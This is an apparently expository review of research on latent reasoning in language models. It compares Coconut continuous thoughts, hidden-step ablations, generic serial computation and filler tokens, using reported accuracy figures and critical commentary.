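Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Coconut on four models with seven or eight billion parameters in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* They swapped either Coconut's five thoughts or the written reasoning between MMLU questions. Swapping the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points and changed 53–75% of answers. Swapping the thoughts changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points and 8–23% of answers.

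They also tried to steer the models by making small changes to these states. On a set of harmful requests, altering the written reasoning of two Llama models produced the intended change in about half of cases, while altering the states did so in 5% of cases for one model and never for the other. Written reasoning was not always much easier to steer, however. For a Qwen model, the rates were 11.9% for written reasoning and 9.6% for the states.

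The exchange test is strong evidence that the thoughts contributed little to those MMLU answers. But the researchers had trained the models on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, and MMLU mostly tests knowledge. That training may never have made the thoughts useful for such questions.

In another set of tests, they introduced misleading clues by changing multiple-choice options so that some choices were right unusually often, and by supplementing open questions with passages related to the usual answer. Coconut models relied heavily on both kinds of clue. But any model can learn a biased pattern from its training data, so this counts against continuous thoughts only to the extent that models without them rely less on the clues.

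### Three ways to take away one step

Whether the hidden steps appear necessary can depend on the ablation. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* tested a switchable model on problems it had solved with a block of hidden steps, and zeroing the hidden state did far more harm than randomising it or skipping the steps. The paper also tested all three ablations on the full set of problems.

| Change | Accuracy on all problems | Accuracy on problems solved with hidden steps |
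|---|---|---|
| Replace the state with zeros | 42% | 33.3% |
| Replace it with a random vector of the same length | 72% | 90.5% |
| Skip the hidden steps | 70% | 81.0% |

The researchers conclude that the hidden steps perform important computation specific to each problem. The zeroing result seems to support this, but the random vector result does not, because a random vector contains no information about the problem and yet did the least harm. The model may mainly need an input of normal size in those steps. It also writes a long solution afterwards, which gives it a chance to redo any missing computation.

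Skipping did more harm than random noise in the second column, but the difference may be too small to trust. The percentages match 7, 19 and 17 correct answers out of 21, so if there were only 21 problems, skipping and randomising differed by two correct answers. That column also includes only problems the normal model had solved, so any change could only lower the score. Across all the problems, the two methods differed by two points.

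Other measurements suggest that most of the hidden steps in each block are unnecessary. At every hidden step, the model assigned a probability of about 99% or more to leaving the block, whether or not it later answered correctly. It stayed because the researchers required at least four steps. They conclude that any useful work happens in the first step. On a trigonometry problem, the logit lens showed words such as "inverse" and "angle" at that step, while later steps mostly showed the marker for leaving.

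### Whether any extra computation would do

The particular form of the hidden steps may not matter, even if a model needs them. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, sets out the hypothesis that most gains from reasoning come from additional serial computation, whether a model uses it to write text or to update hidden states. Uniform depth differs in requiring the steps to repeat one operation.

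Wang proposes testing the hypothesis with six conditions. One is a baseline. Two change the written reasoning, one by changing its relevant content and the other as a control that uses as much computation without that content. Two more do the same for hidden states. The sixth adds computation without targeting the written reasoning or the hidden states. If it recovers most of the gains, generic computation is the better explanation.

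The conditions must also use equal resources. Wang measures resource use as a weighted sum of the number of each kind of operation, such as writing a token or calling a checking program. With resource use held equal, interventions on hidden states led by 1.9 points on a revised version of GSM8K, written plans led by 2.3 on questions that required finding facts in several documents, and extra computation led by 3.4 on competition maths. No method was clearly best on programming.

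Such small leads could depend on the chosen weights. The extra-computation methods also included generating several solutions and taking a vote, which a computer can do in parallel. A win for voting is therefore evidence that more computation helps, but not specifically that more serial computation helps.

A matched test of continuous thoughts would equalise the training data, the curriculum and the number of layers in sequence. Aswal and colleagues' pause-token model matches Coconut's positions and curriculum, but it runs 12 layers in sequence where Coconut runs 84. Coconut's 9-point lead on arithmetic could therefore come from the content of its thoughts or from the extra depth. Comparing six thoughts with seven loops of the same layers would equalise the depth and test whether the form of the computation matters, though the loops would also update every position in the question.

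More serial steps are not enough by themselves. The steps must advance the problem, and the model must stop when they no longer do. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, a Coconut model trained with 21 thoughts was no more accurate than one trained with six. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) finds that once the right answer has begun to form, further hidden steps bring diminishing returns and can even weaken that answer.

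### Filler tokens in larger models

Filler tokens are ordinary text with no bearing on the question, such as a row of dots. Wang counts gains from them as direct support for generic serial computation. But filler tokens, like pause tokens, add only parallel computation. This is true even if the model writes the dots itself, because it feeds back the same dot each time.

Early results were mostly negative. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler tokens could match written reasoning on certain tasks after suitable training, but noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them on common benchmarks. Many later models do benefit without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer maths problems without written reasoning. Counting to 300 first raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition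 problems, and meaningless Latin text worked equally well. On generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 43% to 57% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 32%. Repeating the question instead raised Gemini 3 Pro to 68%, so the counting caused the drop rather than the extra positions.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined what happens at the extra positions in two large open models.

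| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a given number | 54% → 72% | – |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find the last letter of a capital's name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

One question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The model can look up 74 and 6 in parallel and then add them. With ten dots, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

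Brauer and colleagues then replaced the stored information at the dots with that from another question. On the first task in the table, this moved the other question's answer from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, but the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases. The dots therefore contain information that affects the answer, but usually not enough to determine it.

The chain of equations shows how computing with dots differs from written reasoning. In written solutions, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. With dots, the computation extended over more positions, but earlier values still appeared in earlier layers and the answer in later ones, as they did without filler. The model seems to perform its usual single-pass computation, and the extra positions can double accuracy on a task with dependent steps without adding serial depth.

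Filler can help a model even when none of the work on the question happens in the filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models and found gains of up to 13 points, depending on the model, the task and the choice of filler. In one multiplication test, Qwen3-235B kept its gain when they stopped the filler from attending to any earlier text. The filler could not have worked on the multiplication there, so it must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. With the larger Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or colours used as filler lowered multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped using the required answer format.

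Such effects may also explain why the gain from fillers shows no consistent trend with model size. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), fillers added up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice tests, and smaller models generally gained more. Greenblatt found the reverse on maths, where weak models gained little or nothing. A small model might gain on a multiple-choice test because the filler helps it follow the format rather than do more reasoning.

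*The Temporal Residual* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of parallel and serial steps. It adds feedback to a pretrained model by carrying a hidden state from each token to the next, so that filler tokens become serial steps. After training with filler tokens, using them raised accuracy by 10 points in the model with feedback and lowered it in the model without. Setting the carried state to zero at the filler positions removed the gain. Zeroing the state can itself harm the model, but the model without feedback is a separate control with the same extra positions.
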